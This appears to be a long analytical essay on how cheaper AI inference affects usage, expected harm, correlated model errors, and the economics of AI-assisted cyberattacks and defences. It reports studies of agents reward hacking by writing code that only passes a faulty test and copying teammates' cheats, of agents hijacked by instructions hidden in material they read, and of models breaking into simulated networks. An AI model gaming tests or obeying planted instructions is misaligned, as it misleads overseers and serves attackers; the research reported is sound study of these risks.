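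This is good evidence against a rapid shift to agents that run continuously, because their growing share of tokens would have raised the Sunday figure. It is weaker evidence about how large their share is now. Tokens spread evenly over the week would put 14.3 per cent on Sunday. If the rest of AI use followed the same pattern as company card transactions, the Sunday figure would imply no round-the-clock use. But company cards also pay for travel, meals and automatic subscriptions, and office work may drop more on Sundays than those do. If only 2 per cent of human-directed use fell on a Sunday, a total of 6.3 per cent would mean that about 35 per cent of tokens came from round-the-clock use, down from about 63 per cent in late 2025 by the same calculation.

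Unattended work can also be concentrated on weekdays. One reader replied to Kharazian that customer requests arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that handled them all without human help would still be busiest from Monday to Friday. The call-sorting model would have the same pattern if the company's phone lines closed at weekends. Timing can show when people start work or when customers ask for it, but not whether anyone reads the result. The reader suggested recording who started each run and who acted on its output, which would be far better evidence of whether people were involved.

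Use of very cheap models is especially easy to miss in data on spending or tokens. At Haiku 5.5's prices, a company can sort a million calls a month for $1,000. If it also spends $99,000 a month on coding agents, at $1 per million tokens, sorting the calls accounts for 1 per cent of its spending and 5 per cent of its tokens. Yet the sorting involves a million separate decisions that nobody checks. The company could double the number of calls without visibly changing its weekly pattern of use.

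Some of the cheapest use may not appear in Ramp's data. Ramp found that only 6.4 per cent of businesses that spend on AI used routing platforms such as OpenRouter, which it treats as an upper limit on the adoption of open-weight models. On OpenRouter itself, open-weight models handled 78 per cent of tokens in late November 2026. Ramp's customers are probably closer to the typical American business than OpenRouter's are, but the two groups evidently use AI very differently. Neither company's data includes the tokens of self-hosted models.

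Ramp has also used the share of cached tokens as a sign of agentic use. In early November, it reported that this share was less than half as large for Google as for its competitors, and concluded that Google lagged in agentic work. Worse caching could account for part of the gap. The developer Wilksch, who tested several models on agent tasks, found that Google's automatic caching often failed in the middle of a job. On OpenRouter, however, only a few small providers still cached less than 70 per cent of agentic input by September, and the best cached about 96 per cent. If Ramp's customers got similar rates, worse caching would lower Google's share by little more than a quarter, which is too little to explain the whole gap, so Google probably does have less agentic use among these businesses.

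A high share of cached tokens doesn't prove that an agent is at work, though. A program that labels emails one at a time, with the same long instructions for every email, also uses mostly cached tokens. A high share doesn't prove that the work is unattended either, because an agent resends its history whether or not someone is watching.

OpenRouter's data come closest to measuring supervision of individual steps. The median gap between requests from an agentic key in October was 8.5 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for a human key. Hardly anyone can repeatedly read and judge an agent's latest action that quickly. But OpenRouter uses these gaps to decide which keys are agentic, so some of the difference results from the definition. One key may also run several agents at once, which shortens the gaps. OpenRouter notes that a person may be supervising an agentic key closely.

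The findings from Ramp and OpenRouter can both be true. A programmer who starts an agent on a weekday morning, leaves it to take a hundred steps and reads the finished code after lunch would produce agentic tokens during office hours. In most business use of agents, a person probably starts the task and reads the result, with little supervision in between. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the output a person ever sees when cheap models do small, repeated tasks.

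### Cheaper models or better ones

Agents were in wide use before they were cheap to run. Agent use overtook human use on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, though a month earlier it had still cost more per token. OpenRouter notes that only a few developers then had models that could work well on their own for long. The early growth of agents therefore came mainly from better models, which could finish jobs that earlier ones could not.

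The later growth is harder to attribute. While the average price for agentic keys fell by 88 per cent, open-weight models became good enough for agent work and many customers moved to them, so those customers got a lower price and a new choice of capable models at the same time. Spending on OpenRouter also began to lag behind token use in early October, which suggests that some customers used the lower prices partly to control their budgets.

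For simpler work, price probably matters more. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less capable than the best models of early 2025, so new abilities are unlikely to explain the increase in use after its launch. Many older models could already identify customer complaints about faulty products, but using them to do this a million times a month was too expensive.

Better models and lower prices also reduce review in different ways. As models make fewer mistakes, companies have less reason to check valuable work. Another of Kharazian's readers cited AT&T, which reportedly starts all its agent systems under human oversight and gives them more autonomy only when their accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. Lower prices, by contrast, lead companies to give models tasks that were never worth a person's time, and make it tempting to replace human checks with cheaper checks by another model.

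A price cut for an existing model, such as Luna's in July, does not change its error rate. Companies with good reasons to review its work will probably keep doing so, unless they use a model to do the checking. The formula predicts that much of the new work will be small, repetitive and unreviewed, with some longer jobs from customers who already run agents. OpenAI or OpenRouter could test this by comparing customers' requests from before and after the cut.

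## How expected harm grows with use

A price cut leads people to give a model more work, and nobody checks much of the new work. How much extra harm follows depends on what the work is and how often the model gets it wrong. For each kind of use, multiply the number of uses by the per-use failure rate and by the severity, which is the average harm that one failure does. Adding up the results gives the expected harm:

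expected harm = sum over all kinds of use of (number of uses × per-use failure rate × severity)

Suppose a company uses Luna to sort a million emails and approve 10,000 refunds each month. Suppose also that Luna misfiles one email in 1,000, which costs $5 each time, and gets one refund in 200 wrong, which costs $200 each time. The expected monthly harm is then $5,000 from the emails and $10,000 from the refunds, even though there are a hundred times as many emails.

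The company has to calculate each kind of use separately. If it multiplied the total number of uses by the average failure rate and the average severity, it would get about $7,300, less than half the true figure, because the job with the costlier failures also fails more often. It is easy to make the same mistake with published averages. According to Cosmic, a software company, Anthropic found that 73 per cent of agents' tool calls (single actions, such as running a program) appeared to have a human in the loop and that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Multiplying the remaining 27 per cent by 0.8 per cent gives an estimate of about 2,200 irreversible, unsupervised actions in every million. The true number could be anything from zero to 8,000, depending on how many of the irreversible actions humans supervise.

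### Volume, mix and safety per use

Expected harm can change because people use the model more, because they use it for different things, or because each use becomes safer or more dangerous. If each change is a ratio of new to old, the three multiply:

change in expected harm = change in volume × change in mix × change in safety per use

Suppose that after a price cut the company uses the model to sort 3 million emails and approve 60,000 refunds, and that a new version halves both failure rates. Total use is 3.03 times what it was. Refunds make up a larger share of the work, which would raise the average harm per use 1.65-fold at the old failure rates, but the new version halves that average. Expected harm is therefore 3.03 × 1.65 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it was, even though the model fails half as often at each task.

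The mix can matter a great deal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The risk was moderate or severe in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development, but in about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle. If a chatbot had only these two uses, with rates of 1 and 8 per cent, an increase in the share of relationship and lifestyle conversations from 20 to 40 per cent would raise the overall rate from 2.4 to 3.8 per cent, even with no change in the model.

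It is often hard to tell a change in the mix of users and uses from a change in the safety of the models. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users had sent feedback. They could not tell from the data whether the models had become worse, different people were sending feedback, or users had come to trust AI more.

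### The chance of at least one failure

For some harms, the important question is whether they happen at all. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows the results for a failure that occurs once in a million uses on average.

| Uses | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one |
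|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |

A developer that tested the model 10,000 times before release would probably not see this failure. A single customer sending Luna the permitted maximum of about 43 million requests a day would see it about 43 times a day.

Some disasters can happen only once, such as the destruction of an archive that has no copy. The expected harm is the severity of the disaster multiplied by the chance that it happens, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. A fivefold increase in use raises a 1 per cent chance to 4.9 per cent, a 20 per cent chance to 67 per cent, and a 63 per cent chance to 99 per cent. Expected harm therefore rises almost in proportion to use while the disaster is unlikely, and levels off only once it is probable.

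### An 80 per cent price cut, worked through

An 80 per cent price cut, like Luna's in July 2026, multiplies use by 5 raised to the power of the elasticity. If the mix of uses stays the same, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor to keep expected harm constant.

| Elasticity | Use after the cut | Failure rate that keeps harm constant | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% of the old rate | 55% |
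| 1 | 5.0 times | 20% of the old rate | 80% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 9% of the old rate | 91% |

At an elasticity of one, the failure rate has to fall by the same percentage as the price to keep expected harm from rising. For AI use as a whole, the elasticity is likely 0.2 to 0.8 in the first few months and 0.7 to 1.5 over a year or more, though use of a single model can respond more strongly. Unless the developer updates the model or adds filters, the failure rate stays the same and expected harm rises with use.

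Suppose a price cut also shifts use towards work that nobody reviews. Before the cut, customers give the model a million jobs a month and review 800,000 of them. The model fails in 1 per cent of jobs, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the failures in the jobs they review. After the cut, the number of jobs rises fivefold, but most of the new ones go unreviewed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
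| Reviewed jobs | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unreviewed jobs | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Uncaught failures in reviewed jobs | 800 | 1,000 |
| Uncaught failures in unreviewed jobs | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| All uncaught failures | 2,800 | 41,000 |

Use has grown 5-fold and uncaught failures nearly 15-fold. To bring uncaught failures back to 2,800, the developer would have to cut the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 0.07 per cent.

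However, some uncaught failures do more damage than others, and companies tend to leave the least important work unreviewed. If an uncaught failure in an unreviewed job does a tenth of the damage of one in a reviewed job, the average harm per job is the same for both. Expected harm then rises 5-fold, in line with use. The shift away from review is dangerous to the extent that companies skip it for jobs where failures do serious damage, or where the harm falls on someone else.

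These figures describe one model. To find the effect on everyone, subtract the failures that other models would have made in the work that moved. If a share *d* of the model's new work came from other models, and those models fail *r* times as often at it, then

change in all models' failures = rise in this model's failures × (1 − *d* × *r*)

In the example, the model's uncaught failures rise by 38,200. OpenRouter's discount suggested, very roughly, that 70 per cent of the new use came from other models. If those models fail as often as this one, total uncaught failures across all models rise by about 11,500. If they fail half as often, the total rises by about 24,800, and if they fail twice as often, it falls by about 15,300. The total doesn't change if they fail about 1.4 times as often. This assumes that customers who switch models don't also stop reviewing the work.

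The choice of model can change expected harm substantially. NIST, the American standards institute, tested agents for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Switching from that DeepSeek model to one of the American ones would therefore remove more than 90 per cent of this risk.

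Such comparisons go out of date quickly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), by NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack the American closed models.

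Which models lose work also depends on whether the change is an upgrade or a price cut. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took work from its predecessor but had no obvious effect on other developers' models. An upgrade like that reduces harm on the work that moves if it is safer than the developer's previous model. A price cut can draw work from many models at once, and perhaps nobody knows how often each of them failed at that work.

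### Small rates among hundreds of millions of users

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so the two groups contained about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

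Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. At the old rates, the groups would have grown to 630,000 and 1.35 million people from higher use alone.

OpenAI counted people whose conversations contained certain signs, which doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got useful help. The detection software also makes mistakes, and because these conditions are so rare, even a low error rate can distort the count. Suppose that 70 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Of those 100,000 users, it would flag 63 correctly and about 100 by mistake.

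In the formula, these people count towards the number of uses, because a bad reply in any of their conversations could do serious harm. To estimate the harm, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT replies badly and how often a bad reply makes things worse. In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable reply 91 per cent of the time. We can't infer that 9 per cent of the 1.2 million people, or 108,000 a week, got a bad reply, because OpenAI had picked test cases that models were likely to fail. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

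For real traffic, OpenAI published only how much it estimated the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies. The estimated reduction was 65 per cent in conversations about severe mental illness and suicide, and about 80 per cent in conversations that showed emotional reliance on ChatGPT. A 65 per cent reduction offsets a 2.9-fold increase in use, and an 80 per cent reduction offsets a 5-fold one. Safety work can therefore keep up with a large price cut, at least for a known problem that gets this much attention. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, and a company cannot organise a similar effort against a failure it hasn't noticed.

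Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found these signs for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people rarely return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

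The ratings are uncertain too. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels. A company that relied on user reports would probably miss the problem, because users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

### When copies fail together

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, but every copy of Luna has the same trained parameters, so an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too. Suppose that Luna misfiles an average of 100 of a company's million daily emails. If the failures are independent, the daily number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they all have one cause, such as an unusual date format, Luna might misfile nothing on 9,999 days and all million emails on the next, which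 also averages 100 a day.

Correlation between failures doesn't change their expected number, but it can raise the expected harm. Employees can find and correct 100 misfiled emails in a day, but a million would overwhelm them. If a disaster can happen only once, correlation lowers the expected harm, because more of the failures come after the disaster has already happened. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a model can never make a certain catastrophic mistake and a 10 per cent chance that it makes it once in 100,000 uses. The average rate is one in a million, which would make the mistake almost certain over 5 million independent uses. The true chance is only about 10 per cent, because a model without the flaw never makes the mistake, however much people use it.

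Shared errors also weaken the case for using cheap models to check one another. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran simulated betting markets with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On each question the copies bet on a true answer or a false one, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If *N* copies have errors with correlation ρ, they contain as much information as this many independent forecasters:

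*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand copies. Begin and colleagues tried markets of 5 to 40 copies and found that adding more did not improve accuracy. Mixing two models raised the figure for ten forecasters to about 2.3.

If one automatic check misses half of all errors, five independent checks would miss about 3 per cent. Five checks by the same model may miss far more, because their mistakes can be correlated. Begin and colleagues tested only open-weight models, on questions designed to catch popular misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower for other work.

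Buying models from several developers gives less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

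Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been poorly qualified, in which case careful human recruiters would also have agreed on rejecting them. But where the models share a mistake, it harms the same people wherever they apply.

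Correlated errors can make models seem more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But any sensible forecaster gives a low probability to an event that nobody saw coming, so a surprise makes all of them wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can agree more than chance predicts just because some questions are harder than others.

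For a company counting simultaneous failures, it matters little whether the cause is an error peculiar to one model or a case too hard for any model, since every copy fails either way. The cause does affect the remedy, because a second model can catch errors peculiar to the first but not those that every model makes. Shared parameters also have an advantage, since a developer who finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for all customers at once.

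### Agents that copy each other

When agents can see each other's work, one agent's failure can cause another's, and the failure rate then depends on how many agents there are and how they are connected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, four fifths of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems in which correct code always failed one faulty test. They had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected. Of the Luna agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated in this way, compared with 94 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

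Part of that jump came from the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a later experiment, 44 per cent of Luna agents cheated when given this sentence and no cheat to copy. Adding one accepted cheat raised the figure to 96 per cent, so the example also had a large effect. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents that then saw one in the team's records still cheated.

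Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. Every agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of this gap could arise because agents are more likely to cheat on certain problems, whether or not they are neighbours, but the experiments that randomly varied what agents saw also suggest copying. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the 191 agents whose behaviour was not fixed in advance rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent, or about 57 agents, three rounds later. About 13 would have cheated at the rate for agents working alone.

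Team size alone did not cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 that had no earlier work to look at. The cheating also did not always spread. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 per cent, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The choice of model mattered most, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

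These results apply to agents that share code, records or messages. A million separate requests to label emails can't influence each other, so adding more won't raise the failure rate in this way. Cheaper inference is more likely to raise the rate if companies use the savings to replace single agents with large teams. Testing one agent at a time would then understate the risk, even if the tests measured each agent perfectly.

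Other studies, in simpler settings, confirm that a group can behave differently from its members. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had simulated agents meet in pairs and choose between two words, earning points if their choices matched. For one pair of words, agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred the first when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a small trial may not show what a large group will do.

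*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger. Neither study measured real damage, and a preference for a word is very different from an accident.

### Harms that level off or replace others

In the basic sum, the thousandth failure adds as much harm as the first, which is wrong for some harms. Once a person's medical records are public, leaking them again adds little. More generally, harm levels off when repeated use affects the same people. Suppose each conversation has a 1 per cent chance of convincing a user of some false and damaging belief. After 10 conversations each, about 10 per cent of users hold it, and after 50, about 40 per cent do, a fourfold rise for five times as much use. Another fivefold increase, from 100 to 500 conversations,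 raises the share only from 63 to 99 per cent.

It therefore matters whether cheaper inference brings in new users or leads existing ones to use models more. If the number of users grows fivefold and each has as many conversations as before, so does the number of people with the false belief. OpenAI counted signs of suicidal thinking both ways, reporting them for 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.05 per cent of messages, though it used a broader definition for messages. A forecast based on messages could overestimate the number of people at risk if existing users write more.

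Cheap AI can also replace something more dangerous. If clerks misfile 2 per cent of a million emails and a model misfiles 1 per cent, giving the work to the model prevents 10,000 mistakes, even though the model's own mistakes rise from zero to 10,000. Sometimes nobody would do the work without the model. If a model overlooks a customer's call about an overheating battery, it does no new harm when the company would otherwise never have checked its calls, but it does when the company has come to rely on the model and closed its safety hotline.

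### The benefits that the sum leaves out

Expected harm omits the value of the work and any accidents that the work prevents, so a rise in expected harm is not in itself a reason to keep a model expensive. If the model that checks customer calls finds a faulty battery early, for example, the company and its other customers both benefit.

However, the buyer's gain from each new task can't exceed the fall in the task's cost, because otherwise the task would have been worth doing at the old price. In the earlier example, the price cut lowered the token cost of checking a call from 1 cent to 0.1 cents, so a company that starts checking calls because of the cut gains at most 0.9 cents per call. Suppose that one checked call in a million led to a leak of the caller's bank details, and that the caller lost $10,000 without compensation. The expected harm would be 1 cent per call, so this new use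 would do more harm than good unless other people gained from the checks.

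## Cheaper attacks and cheaper defences

The amount of misuse depends on how many attacks are worth an attacker's time and money. Attackers want the harmful result, choose how often to try for it and can repeat whatever worked, so developers can't forecast misuse as they would accidents, by multiplying ordinary use by a failure rate. Cheaper inference makes more attacks worthwhile, much more so for some crimes than for others, but it also helps defenders.

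### When an attack is worth trying

An attempt pays for the attacker if

chance of success × gain > model cost + labour + other inputs + expected cost of being caught

Other inputs to an attack might be rented servers, stolen passwords or laboratory materials. An attacker who is caught could face anything from a closed account to years in prison.

Labour used to be the main cost of spear phishing, in which a criminal uses personal details to win each victim's trust. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) calculated that automating the research on victims would make such attacks about as quick as sending everyone the same email. Tokens were already cheap in 2023, when *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* put the cost of an email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put it at 0.2 to 0.4 cents with GPT-4o.

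Building the system costs far more. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that development takes about 260 hours, and that with around 5,000 targets the system earns more than expert phishing by hand. At $20 an hour, development would cost $5,200, or $1.04 for each of 5,000 targets. The table compares this attack after an 80 per cent cut in model prices with two others whose costs are invented, after the same cut.

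| Attempt | Model cost before the cut | All other costs | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a company's network | $160 | $40 | 64% |
| Phishing one person by email | $0.003 | $1.04 | 0.2% |
| Making a dangerous substance | $1,000 | $200,000 | 0.4% |

The price cut matters most for the break-in. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the cut lowers the minimum a successful break-in must bring in to be worthwhile from $2,000 to $720. Shops and clinics that had too little to steal may then become worth attacking.

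For phishing by email, cheap models have already had most of their effect. Further price cuts would matter more for fraud that needs many more tokens, such as weeks of conversation with each victim. They would also matter more if cheap coding agents shortened the 260 hours of development. For the dangerous substance, the price of the model hardly matters, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and skilled people. A lower price would not replace any of that skill, though a more capable model might replace some of it.

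Attackers can sometimes make up for a weak model by trying again. On average,

cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance of success

Suppose a strong model breaks into a network every time for $170, while a weak one costs $1.20 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The weak model is cheaper, at $120 per success. But if the risk of getting caught adds an expected cost of $10 to every attempt, a success costs $1,120 with the weak model and $180 with the strong one. Detection therefore does most to discourage cheap attacks that usually fail, and it becomes a more important deterrent as tokens get cheaper.

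### What AI-assisted attacks cost

The best measurement of the cost of a complete attack comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the fastest cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429.

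The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A security team might have made a large difference. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on tasks that required it to avoid detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The $168 is therefore the cost of using the model to break into an unwatched network, and a criminal would also have to get past the safeguards or obtain a model without them.

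Ability mattered more than price in the Zero Energy test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so making it cheaper would not have helped an attacker much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its list price was only a fifth lower, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens.

Finding a new method of attack can cost much more than using one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, the company's model, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, with occasional guidance from a researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The resulting attack cut the expected effort of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so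 a criminal would have gained nothing from the attack.

A government could already afford a $100,000 search for a working attack method. If the cost fell to $20,000, more criminal groups could afford one, and the government could examine five schemes for the same $100,000. A working method can be used against many victims, so even one expensive discovery may pay for itself.

For ordinary software flaws, a price cut pays off only for those who already find them. *BountyBench* (2025) ran agents on 40 tasks with known bounties, which organisations pay for reports of flaws. When the agents had to find the flaws themselves, one using Claude 3.7 spent $203 on tokens and earned $1,025 in bounties. One using DeepSeek-R1 spent $115 and earned $125, and one using OpenAI's o3 spent $368 and earned nothing. If tokens were 80 per cent cheaper, the DeepSeek agent's profit would rise from about $10 to $102,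 but the o3 agent would still lose $74.

The cheapest model also did almost as well as a much more expensive one in *CyberChainBench* (2026), which tested agents on flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 per cent on exploiting the flaws at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 per cent at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 20.2 per cent at $14.92. The benchmark put DeepSeek V4's total takings at $44.7 million. A few dollars in tokens would not deter a thief when the possible gain is so large. Lower prices matter more for searching thousands of contracts that each hold little money or probably have no flaw.

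Real attacks became more common in autumn 2026, after the sharpest price cuts. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper, largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers.

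The timing fits with cheaper inference leading to more attacks, but better hacking software and more capable open models would have had the same effect. The NCSC gave no count of attacks that would help separate these causes. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, which suggests they were trying old methods faster and more often. The illegal resellers also show that criminals may pay more or less than a model's list price.

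### Who gains from greater efficiency

Falling costs help small groups and rich ones in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, studied this for the cost of training a model. They express a model's performance as a function of the money invested:

performance = *f*(investment)

The function *f* combines the number of operations a dollar buys with the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021.

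When *f* improves, a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data that training needs.

Together, the two effects imply that the biggest investors reach a dangerous capability first. Smaller companies reach it later and individuals later still, but by then the biggest investors have usually moved further ahead and have had time to prepare defences. Their lead shrinks if performance nears a ceiling, where a better model is hardly more useful. Safety then depends more on whether the capability favours attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts how proteins behave, which might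 not find a cure for a toxic agent even if a slightly weaker program had helped to design the agent.

Unlike training, inference is available to small buyers, who can rent the best model on the day it goes on sale. Lower prices let each buyer do more with it. At $168 per run, an attacker with $1,000 can pay for about 6 runs and a security company with $1 million for about 6,000. If the price falls by 80 per cent, the attacker can pay for about 30 runs and the company for about 30,000. The company still has a thousand times as many runs, but the extra runs protect its customers only if they find flaws that the attacker would otherwise find first.

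Open-weight models spread capabilities faster than falling training costs do, because one developer pays for training and everyone else can download the model. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025.

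They were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. In a long simulated attack on a company network, a 100-million-token run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking. Its low price was therefore most useful for short, simple tasks.

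Besides lowering the model cost, open weights let attackers remove the safeguards. Attackers also have no account to lose, and the developer cannot withdraw the model later. An attacker still needs suitable hardware, and the victim may still notice the attack. The AI Security Institute cautioned that the gap between open and leading models might not stay this short, because it could not tell from its results whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

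### How defenders use cheaper inference

Defenders can buy the same cheap tokens, and some get the best models before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

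Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities and 217 fixes. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

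The record probably understates the number of fixes. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the detailed record but 421 on Anthropic's dashboard. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Even so, 421 was less than 2 per cent of the 26,153 findings at the time.

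Many of the findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. VulnCheck also found that attackers were known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The low number could mean that the findings mattered little, as VulnCheck concluded, or that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

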